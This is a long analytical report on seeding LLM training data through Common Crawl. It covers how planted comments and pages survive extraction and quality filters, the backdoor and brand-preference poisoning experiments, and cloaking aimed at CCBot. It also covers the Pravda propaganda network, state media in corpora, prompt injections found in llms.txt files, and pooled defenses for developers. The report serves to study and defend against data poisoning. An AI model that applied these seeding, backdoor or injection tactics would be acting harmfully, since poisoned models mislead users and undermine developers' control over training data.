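Anyone can download UT1 and the classifiers, and the papers describe the rules. The seller can run a draft through all of them and reword it until it passes. FastText takes little compute, so he does not need a large budget. For OLMo 2, he also knows the exact passing score.

A page with a high quality score can appear in the training data more than once. *Olmo 3* describes how Ai2 sorted web pages into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality levels, and repeated the best pages in the training mix. In one example, the mix excludes the bottom 40 percent of pages and includes the top 5 percent seven times. A seeder who tunes a page to Ai2's public classifier could get it repeated several times. The page would have to outscore others on the same topic, but the seeder can see those pages because Ai2 publishes its data.

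He can't test a page this way against a private classifier. At best, he can test it against the public ones and hope that the private one scores similar writing highly. How well that works depends on how similar the classifiers' training examples are, which outsiders usually can't check.

Auditors benefit from publication for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues measured what the filters miss by running the pipelines themselves, and Penedo and colleagues found the mistakes in UT1 by trying it on their own pages. If a private filter has similar faults, only its owner can find them.

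Keeping the filters described here secret would do little to prevent seeding, because the migraine page can probably pass most of them without any tuning. Secrecy would matter more for a filter built to detect planted text.

### Errors that spread with a filter

When developers share a filter, they also share its mistakes. Baack mentions that C4's word list removed harmless LGBTQ pages, so those pages are missing for everyone who trains on C4. Developers can also repeat the mistake by applying the same filter to other data. Lucie's developers applied C4's filtering, including the removal of pages with "toxic" words, to text from RedPajama. A list like this can remove an honest page about sexual health and keep the migraine page, which has no reason to use any of the words.

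A classifier can cause the opposite problem by favoring text that developers would rather leave out. *Gaperon* (2025) examines this for benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, makes the model's score too high. To find out why contamination had risen between the first OLMo and OLMo 2, Gaperon's developers hid 35 benchmark documents in a large web corpus, ranked all the text with four quality classifiers, and checked where the 35 documents ranked.

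In general, the classifiers that selected the most useful training text also ranked the benchmark documents highest. The effect on the corpus is simple to calculate:

new share = old share × (fraction of benchmark pages kept ÷ fraction of all pages kept)

If a classifier kept, hypothetically, a tenth of all pages, including every benchmark page, benchmark pages would make up ten times as large a share of the corpus as before. The same calculation applies to planted pages.

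The experiment was small, and it measured rankings, not the effect on a trained model. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably raise the benchmark documents' rankings, so the problem seems to come from how developers train a classifier and may not affect every classifier. DCLM's classifier probably ranks benchmarks highly because they consist largely of questions and answers, as do its positive examples.

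An error in the archive itself affects even more developers. On September 22, 2022, two days before its next crawl began, Common Crawl added a faulty setting to its crawler's exclusion list. The setting blocked some two-part country domains (endings of the same form as co.uk), and Common Crawl did not fix it until October 27, 2023. No developer could recover the missing pages by filtering the affected crawls differently. Developers who combined many years of crawls, as Ai2 did, could still get older or newer copies of some of the pages, but a corpus made only from crawls in those 13 months would lack them.

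### How alike are corpora from the same archive?

Corpora from Common Crawl can still differ widely, depending on which program extracts the text. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, extracted text from the same crawled pages with three free programs, resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText. They then put each version through the same DCLM filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, only 39 percent survived in more than one.

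The three programs identify the main text of a page differently. JusText looks for full sentences and generally drops tables, while trafilatura tries to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse uses simple rules and is the fastest. Their output can differ enough for a page to pass the filters in one version and fail in another. For about a quarter of the domains with at least 50 surviving pages, a single program accounted for 60 percent or more of those pages, so a site can be prominent in one corpus and much less prominent in another.

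The best-known corpora use different programs to extract text from web pages. DCLM uses resiliparse, FineWeb and RefinedWeb use trafilatura, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. C4 and the first Dolma started from the plain text that Common Crawl supplies.

The versions are somewhat more similar than the 39 percent suggests. When two pages are near-copies, deduplication may keep a different one in each version, and Li and colleagues then count them as different pages. To check for this, they deduplicated the combined set again, which removed another 7 to 8 percent of the tokens. If a similar share of pages was removed, and every removal matched two pages that had each survived in only one version, the overlap would rise to about 50 percent.

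Even 39 percent is far more than chance would produce. If the three versions had each kept a random tenth of the pages, only about 10 percent of the surviving pages would have been in more than one version. In the study, each surviving page appeared in 1.4 to 1.8 of the three versions on average. A page in one corpus is therefore much more likely than a random page to be in another, but this is far from certain.

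That average includes pages with complicated layouts, but a seeder can choose a simple one. All three programs probably extract much the same text from a page with a headline and eight plain paragraphs, and the seeder can run them to check. The differences between extractors may therefore protect developers less against a careful seeder than the 39 percent suggests. They also don't protect developers who share a finished corpus, such as those who train on DCLM-Baseline.

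Developers' corpora will also have more pages in common if many of them combine the output of several extractors. Li and colleagues recommend this because it gave them up to 71 percent more tokens (58 percent after the second deduplication) with no loss on standard benchmarks. A planted page would then need to survive only one of a developer's extractors.

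## Can one seeding campaign reach many models?

The supplement seller could also recommend his capsules without a website of his own, by commenting under other people's articles on pages that Common Crawl already visits. Graf and colleagues estimated how often such a comment would reach a finished training corpus, using a method called HalfLife. Earlier research on poisoned training data had mostly assumed that the text would reach the corpus, or had looked only at a few known sources such as Wikipedia.

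### From a comment to a corpus

HalfLife multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(text survives filtering)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl and found signs of comment software on 3.4 percent. Without posting anything on real websites, they replaced existing comments in the crawled pages with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then put the altered pages through the steps that Ai2 used for Dolma 3. The extraction program kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters.

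| Stage | Share that passes |
| --- | --- |
| Page has comment software | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All stages | 0.13% |

The result, 0.13 percent, is about one crawled page in 750. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent, with no explanation for the difference.) Deduplication removed nothing further. Genuine comments survived the filters slightly more often than planted ones, at 7.2 percent, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant. In a related test, a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every stage, with a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

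Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 percent is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067 percent share of Dolma 3 documents. The two figures are hard to compare. The 0.13 percent is a share of crawled pages, most of which never reach a corpus, while Wikipedia's is a share of documents in the finished corpus. The 0.13 percent also assumes that someone posts on every page with comment software. And a Wikipedia document is entirely Wikipedia text, while a planted comment is a few dozen words on somebody else's page.

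The 0.13 percent average includes the 96.6 percent of pages without comments, where the seller would not try to post. If he got a comment onto a crawled page, the chance would be 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent.

Posting seeded text may be harder than the study assumes, because a page with comment software doesn't necessarily let strangers post. In the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, had forms that required no account. The appendix must describe a different sample from the main text, because it lists twice as many pages with comments as the main text has pages in total. If the 23 percent also held for the main sample, the overall figure would drop to 0.03 percent for someone who opens no accounts. Spam filters and moderators, which the researchers could not see in the crawled HTML, would reduce it further.

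Some attacks could succeed even at a low percentage. In earlier experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. At 0.13 percent, 250 surviving documents correspond to about 190,000 crawled pages, of which only about 6,500 would have comments. To detect such a campaign, developers would have to find a few thousand short comments among billions of pages.

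The seller, however, wants models to prefer his capsules, and that may take much more text. Graf and colleagues trained small models on Dolma 3 web text mixed with passages that favored one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the lowest rate they tested, one planted token in 100,000, the largest model (1.3 billion parameters) favored the promoted company in 63.7 percent of test comparisons, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. Later tuning removed most of the effect. In a corpus of 30 trillion tokens, the size Microsoft used, the same planting rate would require 300 million planted tokens, or roughly six million surviving comments. A large model might need far fewer, but the experiment does not show whether it would.

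Rewording did not help much either. GPT-4.1 wrote comments, was told which ones had survived, and revised them over several rounds, but survival did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters judge the whole page, and the comment is only a small part of it. A seeder who tunes text to the public filters therefore probably gains more on a page he wrote himself than in a comment section.

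### Advertisements and rewritten text

The result was very different for automated advertisements, which ad networks place on pages without the site owner approving each one. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 pages from the same crawl and found no text ads. Almost 93 percent of the slots were empty. An ad network fills a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

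Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages again in a browser that did. Most of the ads now appeared, but about three quarters of the slots held separate frames, which keep an ad's contents out of the page's own text. Around 6 percent of the slots added text to the page, but it was stray code and links that Google generates when it has no ad to show. None of it came from advertisers, so buying such ads would not get the migraine claim into a corpus. The study left out sponsored articles, which site owners approve and present like their own.

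Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted text survives when a developer has a language model rewrite web pages before training, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-CC. They planted four kinds of text and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the documents in the style of Wikipedia. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 percent of 300 documents. A nonsense word meant to trigger a backdoor survived in 6.7 percent, and strings of random characters in about 1 percent.

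Rewriting would thus stop most backdoors of these kinds but leave about two thirds of the seller's claims in place. It would also make those claims harder to trace, because a developer who found the original comment and searched a rewritten corpus for its exact words would probably miss the paraphrase.

### What several developers would receive

HalfLife's estimate is for Dolma 3's open pipeline. Other developers who use the same crawl share the first stage, so none of them gets the planted text from that crawl if the site does not accept comments or CCBot never visits the page. The later stages can differ. FineWeb's developers turned off their extraction program's option to keep comments, so they probably kept far fewer than 71.9 percent. A multilingual corpus would not apply the English filter, which removed about 60 percent of the pages that reached it.

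Suppose five developers train on the crawl that captured the seller's comment, and each one's extraction and filtering keep 4 percent of such comments. The comment will reach 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 developers on average. This is true whether their filters agree or not, but agreement changes how the risk is spread:

| | Identical filters | Independent filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of developers reached | 0.2 | 0.2 |
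| Chance of reaching at least one | 4% | 18% |
| Chance of reaching all five | 4% | about 1 in 10 million |
| Average number reached, if at least one is | 5 | 1.1 |

If all five developers use identical filters, one that finds the comment in its own data knows that the other four have it too. If their filters are independent, each of the others still has only a 4 percent chance of having it. The partial overlap among corpora made with different extraction programs suggests that real developers are somewhere in between.

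If the seller instead posts a thousand comments, all worded differently and on unrelated pages, each developer receives about 40 of them, whether or not the filters keep the same pages. The overlap between filters affects only whether the five developers receive the same 40, so different filters do little to protect them from a campaign like this.

Using different filters is more useful when the thousand texts are alike, for example because they share a template or a site. A filter may then accept or reject nearly all of them together. If all five developers use that filter, the campaign gets into all five corpora or none. If their filters differ, it may get into one corpus but not the other four.

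None of this includes private crawls. HalfLife used Common Crawl as a stand-in for what AI companies collect, but Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the companies' own crawlers may differ in which pages they visit and when.

### Lists of addresses and timed snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that one change on the web could reach everyone who used a public dataset. The paper examined ten datasets, most of them collections of captioned images such as LAION-400M. The publishers of these image collections distributed lists of web addresses rather than the images, partly for copyright reasons, and each user downloaded the images from those addresses.

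When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put up different images without changing the list. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that receives the replacements. In 2023, domains hosting 0.01 percent of LAION-400M's images would have cost $60. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because some of its domains had expired during the year its developers spent collecting it.

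To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, returned an error message to every request, and counted the requests. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M, and trained a model on the altered dataset. Sixty percent of the time, the model mislabeled the image they had targeted.

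Datasets that copy a changing source at a known time have a different weakness. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots of its articles, which developers train on. If a vandal changes an article just before the snapshot, the change stays in the snapshot even if an editor reverts the live article minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have altered 6.5 percent of English articles in a snapshot this way. For other languages, the estimates ranged from about 1 to 25 percent. They made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

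Carlini and colleagues proposed a defense for each problem. For lists of addresses, the publisher adds a cryptographic hash of every image, which is a short code that changes if the file changes at all. The user's software then discards any file that does not match its hash. The publishers of six datasets adopted this defense. Carlini and colleagues also added the check as an option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded, so changing this one tool made the defense available to most users.

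Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes, mostly because sites had resized or re-encoded the others. This may be one reason not every dataset adopted hashes. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had none.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections from that day. The one-day hold would have caught about 90 percent of the edits that editors eventually reverted. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but the paper does not report that the organization adopted either measure.

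The hash defense would add little protection to Common Crawl's files. They contain the pages themselves, so a later owner of a domain can't change what users of an old crawl receive. The seller's comment is in the crawl from the start, and a hash would only confirm that it hasn't changed. Common Crawl also has no editors whose corrections it could wait for. Carlini and colleagues suggested that users might trust a claim only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to place it on many websites. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the image datasets.

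### Marketers and the crawl

People who want to influence AI answers for ordinary commercial reasons have been more open about it. Search marketers have begun to target Common Crawl's link rankings because they affect how much of a site the crawler visits. According to a January post by Common Crawl (2026), one consultant built a free tool that shows the ranks of about 18 million domains and how they have changed since 2023. The post recommends using the rankings to compare a site with its competitors and to choose which sites to seek links from.

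It is unclear whether a better rank makes chatbots mention a company more often. The domains that Common Crawl ranks highest are also among those that chatbots cite most, but according to the post, the main reason is probably their genuine authority, and overrepresentation in training data is only a possible contributor.

In June 2026, Common Crawl published *The AI Visibility Audit*, a guide for marketers. In *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, Burns (2026) describes it as five checks that take about 90 minutes and help a site "stay visible in the crawl that trains them". Burns runs Common Crawl's work on web intelligence and also works in search marketing for a software company.

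Common Crawl's *From SEO to AIO* (2025) argues that many sites are missing from the archive by accident. Its example is Children's Hospital Los Angeles, whose web security provider blocked AI crawlers by default, so parents who asked a chatbot where to treat a child with leukemia would not see the hospital. It also argues that when an organization opts out, models still learn about it from reviews and forums, but not from its own account. Sites that publish only in a small language, it adds, may leave too little text for a model to learn from.

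These are reasonable arguments for letting a hospital into the archive, but Common Crawl cannot give the advice only to hospitals. The 2025 post also recommends publishing the same content in several places so that some of it gets through the filters, which would work equally well for the migraine claim. Burns's slogan, "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model", is too strong for developers like Microsoft, which took most of its web pages from its own crawler.

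The main consequence for developers is that a high rank becomes a less reliable sign of quality once people work to raise it. This matters most for proposals to use links to choose training text, such as the one by Badoni and colleagues.

Some site owners now publish llms.txt files for AI systems to read. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* examined 584,107 of these files and found that website plugins had generated two thirds of them. A few contained prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to take control of an AI system that reads them. These mainly endanger systems that browse the web, but they show that the archive already contains text written to manipulate AI.

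### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected seeding campaign is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish posts from Russian state media and Telegram channels. As of November 2026, CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned TigerWeb, the company in occupied Crimea that French investigators had linked to the network, but the sites kept publishing.

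In 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, suspected that the network's sites were mainly for automated systems because they were so unpleasant for people to use. Leaked documents from a different Russian organization, the Social Design Agency, describe plans for reference websites that AI developers would scrape into their datasets, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*. If the documents are authentic, they show that someone in Russia intends to seed training data, but not that it has worked.

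The most direct evidence that Pravda's text has reached the archive comes from an audit of Common Crawl reported in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The audit found content from Pravda and from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China news sites. Brandizzi, in the personal blog post *The Digital Poisoners*, also describes finding Pravda articles in Common Crawl and sorting them into 17 groups by theme. He also looked in Nvidia's Nemotron data, which had been filtered, and called the results "mixed".

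Common Crawl does not remove propaganda, so it is not surprising that the archive contains the articles. To know how many reach a model, one would need to know what share survives its developer's filters, as Graf and colleagues estimated for comments. As a rough upper limit, if all 15 million articles ended up in a collection the size of Dolma 3's after deduplication (9.7 billion documents), they would make up about 0.15 percent of it. The real share in an English corpus must be much lower, because the articles are in 47 languages. It could be higher in a small language, where there is less other text.

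Deduplication might remove many of the articles, because the network copies its material. But deduplication normally keeps one copy of a repeated text, so the claim would survive even if Pravda's version did not. It also misses translated copies.

The Pravda network may also benefit from Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites, on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If Common Crawl's link map includes these links, even one link puts a Pravda domain one step from one of the best-connected domains on the web.

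A developer can block a network like this fairly easily, because it publishes on a limited number of domains. The developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, removed all EU-sanctioned domains from their training data, including Pravda's. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) says that, to its developers' knowledge, nobody had filtered training data for Russian state propaganda before. If they are right, developers left an obvious gap open for about two years after French investigators exposed the network.

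### Chatbots that find the articles by searching

Most of the alarming figures about Pravda come from tests of chatbots, and many chatbots search the web before they answer. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The answers alone do not show whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it in a web search, but Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed the result to training data.

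*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), is mainly about live search. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested subjects that mainstream news hardly covers. Both repeated false or disputed claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of their answers. GDI chose subjects on which a search finds little else, so the percentage does not apply to ordinary questions.

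The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 Russian-influenced chatbot answers about Ukraine each month. It gets this number by multiplying survey results, Google search trends and other rough figures. It too measures answers rather than training data.

The two routes call for different responses. A company can immediately stop its chatbot from citing a site by removing the site from its search results. This will not help if the model learned the claim in training, and any crawl that captured the article will still include it when the company trains its next model.

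### State media in derived corpora

Researchers have measured media that governments run openly much more thoroughly in training data than covert networks. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2, for the websites of known state media, from the BBC to Russia's RT. It found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing repeats from different crawls. All had passed FineWeb's filters, so every developer who trains on these corpora may receive them.

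State media supplied only 0.2 to 0.6 percent of the English pages in each crawl. But the share of state media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The last jump in that share began from about 60 percent in late 2024, when independent broadcasters blocked crawlers and the number of their pages fell several-fold. The number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) likewise warns that uneven blocking by news sites may shift training data toward low-quality or polarized content.

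The 93 percent figure depends partly on a reclassification. In 2025, the database the researchers used moved the US agency behind Voice of America from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

Smaller languages are much more exposed. State media account for 17.8 percent of all Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2. More than half of those, or about one Uyghur page in ten, come from government-controlled outlets. A government could therefore influence a model's Uyghur training text far more than its English training text, with far fewer pages.

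These outlets publish under their own names, so a developer can exclude them by domain. This works less well once other sites copy the text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for Chinese state-coordinated writing in CulturaX, another corpus derived from Common Crawl. They compared its Chinese documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 items from a Communist Party study app.

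Waight and colleagues report that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese part, shared long passages with this material. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Commercial chatbots could also complete distinctive phrases from state media between 3 and 10 percent of the time, which suggests the phrases were in their training data. The researchers think this influence has so far been an unintended result of China's control of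 its domestic press.

Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news domains, so a blocklist of those domains would have missed the rest.

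## What could developers pool, and where in the pipeline?

In a pooled defense, several developers share or jointly fund detection work, data or tools against seeding. The supplement seller's campaign leaves different traces at different stages of the pipeline. For example, when he posts a comment on an old page, the page changes between two crawls. Once someone recognizes one of his texts, others can search their own corpora for copies. The options below run from the archive to the finished corpus.

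| Stage | Option | What it could detect | Who could run it | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Archive | Labels on pages and hosts | pages or hosts with unusual quality scores or links | Common Crawl, or anyone with its index | yes, for quality and topic |
| Archive | Public registry of domains | domains that somebody has reported | Common Crawl | yes, for legal opt-outs |
| Archive | Phrase searches | known wording, such as hidden instructions | anyone | yes, for llms.txt files |
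| Between crawls | Comparing snapshots | sudden new text on an old page | anyone | the data exists |
| Between crawls | Comparing private crawls with Common Crawl | pages that show crawlers different text | developers with their own crawlers | the data exists |
| Processing | Separate treatment of comments | text that outsiders added | developers, through shared tools | partly |
| Processing | Weighing a page's openness | pages where strangers can post | developers, through shared tools | proposed |
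| After processing | Campaign fingerprints | copies of known texts | any group that developers trust | one-off research |
| After processing | Canary strings | documents whose authors want them left out | authors and developers together | yes, for benchmarks |
| After processing | Filtering intermediaries | whatever their staff look for | independent organizations | proposed |

### Quality labels on pages and hosts

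Common Crawl's policy against curating content rules out deleting the migraine page, but Common Crawl could still annotate it. An annotation is a label that leaves the page in the archive, so each user can decide what to do with it. Common Crawl's *Announcing GneissWeb Annotations* (2025) describes labels of this kind, made with tools from IBM's GneissWeb corpus.

IBM published a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set, for the documents in GneissWeb. Common Crawl used it to mark which pages in its crawls meet GneissWeb's quality standard. It then ran IBM's classifiers to label pages by topic, such as medicine, education or technology. The labels work with Common Crawl's index, a table with one row per address, so a user can, for example, search British domains for medical pages that meet the standard. Common Crawl also summarized the labels by host, which lets users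 find hosts where more than half of the high-quality pages are medical.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a web address, a program runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the address into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. For example, if three functions turn an address into positions 4, 19 and 73, the program sets those three bits to 1. To look up the address later, the program computes the positions again and checks whether those bits are all 1.

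If any of the three bits is 0, nobody added the address, because adding it would have set all three to 1 and no bit ever goes back to 0. A Bloom filter therefore gives no false negatives. If all three bits are 1, the address is probably in the set, but other addresses may have set those bits between them, one of them 4 and 73 and another 19. That would be a false positive. With n addresses, m bits and k hash functions, the chance of one is approximately

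(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

Ten bits per address and seven functions give 0.8 percent, and a billion addresses then fit in 1.25 gigabytes.

GneissWeb's filter lists pages worth keeping, so a false positive lets in a page that IBM had rejected. If developers shared a blocklist of seeded pages in this form, a false positive would flag a harmless page. At a false-positive rate of 0.8 percent, the filter would wrongly flag about 18 million pages in a crawl of 2.16 billion. Doubling the filter's size and the number of hash functions would cut that to roughly 150,000. The filter does not contain the addresses themselves, so a seeder could not read the blocklist but could test whether their own pages were on it.

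The existing labels would probably not help against the migraine page. GneissWeb's recipe includes DCLM's classifier, which favors text that answers a question, so a page like the migraine one could get both a quality mark and a "medical" label. A Bloom filter also can't include pages that appeared after its maker compiled the set, so developers can't infer much about a new page from a missing mark.

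Common Crawl suggests a more promising use, looking for hosts with a high link rank but a low GneissWeb score, or the reverse. This might expose a crude link farm. Common Crawl has also released an experimental dataset that describes each of 52.9 million hosts by 128 numbers learned only from links. Someone who had identified one site in a seeding network could look for hosts with similar numbers, though hosts can have similar links for many innocent reasons.

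### The opt-out registry

Common Crawl's registry of legal opt-outs is already a shared list of domains. When it published the list, Common Crawl (2025) explained that many of its users did not know about the legal notices it had received. Seeding creates a similar problem, since one developer may have identified a network of planted sites that the others do not know about.

Publishers' complaints about the registry show what can go wrong. News Media Alliance's *Unauthorized Use of Content for AI Purposes* (2026), a letter to Common Crawl's director, objects that the registry is one of 27 items at the bottom of the home page and that nothing there tells users to avoid the listed content. Common Crawl was still refining the registry months later, according to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026). A developer whose software downloads the crawl files directly might never see the list. A registry of seeded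 domains would work better as a dated file published with every crawl, in a format that filtering software can read.

A shared domain list would also need a way to settle disputes. Publishers ask for their own domains to go on the opt-out list, but seeders won't report themselves, so others would have to report them. The supplement seller could then report an honest competitor. A domain list would also work much better against a network like Pravda, which has its own sites, than against comments scattered across other people's sites.

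### Searching the archive for known phrases

Detection at the archive can be very cheap. Common Crawl located the 584,107 llms.txt files for its study, roughly 8 gigabytes in total, with a single index query that cost about $0.30.

The researchers then searched for phrases addressed to a language model. They found 3,793 files with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional instructions, such as always recommending a product. Ten files matched the most serious category, attempts to override a model's existing instructions. They read all ten and judged four genuine. One was a security researcher's clearly labeled test, and another told the reader to become a catgirl. The six false alarms included a blog and software documentation that explained how such instructions work.

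The full report, Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt*, calls the method "high precision by construction, unknown recall", meaning that most matches should be right but nobody knows how many cases the search missed. In the most serious category, though, only 40 percent of matches were right. The team's search for gambling spam also produced false matches, with "slot" matching appointment slots, a football manager and a Danish castle. Correcting such errors removed more than half the matches.

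The report also looked for signs of hacked sites, such as a language that does not fit the site's country domain. The largest group of mismatches was French text on .co, Colombia's domain. Companies everywhere use .co as a substitute for .com, so most of those sites are probably legitimate.

Phrase searches work best on text openly addressed to a machine. The migraine page contains no instructions, so a phrase search would find it only if investigators already knew some wording to look for.

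### Comparing crawls

If the seller adds a comment to a three-year-old article, an earlier crawl may contain the article without the comment. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing snapshots of the same page and treating pages with new user-submitted text as higher risk.

Common Crawl has much of the material needed to compare pages with their earlier versions. According to its *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), 603 million of that crawl's 2.14 billion pages were at addresses it had never visited before, so about 72 percent had been visited at least once. Browsers can now fetch Common Crawl's data directly, which it recommends for building tools that compare snapshots. Such comparisons would not help with the seller's own new site, which has no earlier version.

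The main difficulty is the number of honest changes. Graf and colleagues found comment software on 3.4 percent of pages, which would be about 73 million pages in the July crawl. If these pages were revisited as often as pages in general, more than 50 million would have an earlier version, and many would have gained ordinary comments since. A new comment is therefore weak evidence of seeding by itself. The same little-known capsules turning up in new comments on 300 unrelated pages within a month would be much stronger evidence. Finding that pattern means searching the whole crawl, and the result would be the same for every developer, so it makes sense to do the search once and share the result.

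A second comparison could expose cloaking, in which a site shows crawlers one text and human visitors another. Common Crawl publishes the network addresses that CCBot uses so that site owners can tell the real crawler from impostors. The seller could use the same list to show CCBot a serious article on migraine and everyone else an ordinary shop. A developer whose private crawler received the shop page might notice that it differs from Common Crawl's copy. Microsoft already collects pages from both sources, so it would only have to keep both copies long enough to compare them.

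The seller could respond by showing the article to every AI crawler he recognizes, and then the two copies would match. To catch that, someone would have to load the page as an ordinary visitor would, from an IP address not known to belong to a crawler. Comparing copies would also produce false alarms, because pages change over time and by location. Baack notes that multilingual sites tend to serve CCBot their English version because its computers are in the United States. Developers could cooperate on this by sharing only the URLs where the main text differed, along with the dates, and keeping their crawls private.

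### Comments and open pages

Current filters work on whole pages, so Graf and colleagues propose handling comments separately during text extraction, either by removing them or by filtering them on their own, for example by quality or age. Extraction programs can already remove comments, and FineWeb's developers set theirs to do so.

Developers would lose good text if they removed every comment. The positive examples for DCLM's classifier include answers Reddit users wrote for each other, so at least some developers consider user-written text among the best on the web. Filtering comments separately would keep more of it, but a few dozen words contain little information for a quality classifier to use. Rules about patterns, such as how often a product name recurs across sites, may be more useful for comments than a quality score.

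Graf and colleagues also suggest flagging pages where strangers can post without an account, or giving them less weight. This would hinder automated commenting, but a seeder can open accounts, and the rule would also penalize carefully moderated open forums. The researchers did not test any of these ideas, so nobody knows how many planted comments the proposals would stop or how much useful text they would remove.

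Extraction is a good place to pool work because many developers use the same few free programs. Carlini and colleagues reached most downloaders of image datasets by adding a hash check to one popular tool, and a better comment option in trafilatura or resiliparse could spread the same way. A change to website software would reach further. Graf and colleagues point out that WordPress runs a significant portion of the pages with comments. If its default settings limited how fast strangers can post, fewer planted comments would reach any crawler, including private ones.

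### Fingerprints of known campaigns

Once a developer finds the seller's campaign, it could send other developers a fingerprint, a short code computed from the text. They could then search their own corpora for matches without revealing what else is in them.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the whole text, which fails if the seller changes a comma. A more tolerant method splits the text into overlapping sequences of, say, five words, hashes each one, and counts how many two documents share. A 300-word text has 296 such sequences, and replacing one word changes at most five of them, so lightly edited copies still match, but a complete rewording shares almost none with the original.

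The llms.txt researchers instead fingerprinted each file's layout. They removed the title, summary, links, numbers and other site-specific details, then hashed the remaining "skeleton". Two skeletons accounted for 30.5 percent of all the files, and both came from the website builder Wix. If the seller produced forty migraine sites from one template, a similar method might group them even though he had reworded every article. But unrelated Wix customers can share a skeleton because they use the same tool, so investigators would need other evidence of a common owner. The method also puts translations of the same template in separate groups, because each language version has its own skeleton.

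Much of what developers would need to fingerprint known campaigns already exists. CheckFirst's Pravda dataset could supply the texts, and Waight and colleagues have matched Chinese state media against a training corpus. A registry of content codes has also proved workable for another purpose. Common Crawl reports that the CommonsDB registry uses such codes to identify 6.5 million openly licensed works.

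However, fingerprints need constant updating. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl wrote that the signatures of parked domains, the placeholder sites on unused addresses, "change rapidly" (reply to Jason, 2024, *Query for all domain names in .com tld*). A seeder who knows that developers share fingerprints has an even stronger reason to change his texts.

Developers should also check web pages for matching fingerprints before a language model rewrites them, because a paraphrase would not match. A developer who records the source URL of each rewritten passage can still remove the passage if someone later identifies the original as seeded.

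### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique sequence of characters that an author puts in a document to ask developers not to train on it. BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks that Google and outside researchers published in 2022, has one in its files. A developer searches its corpus for the string and drops every document that contains it. If a finished model can complete the string from its opening characters, the model has probably trained on some of those documents.

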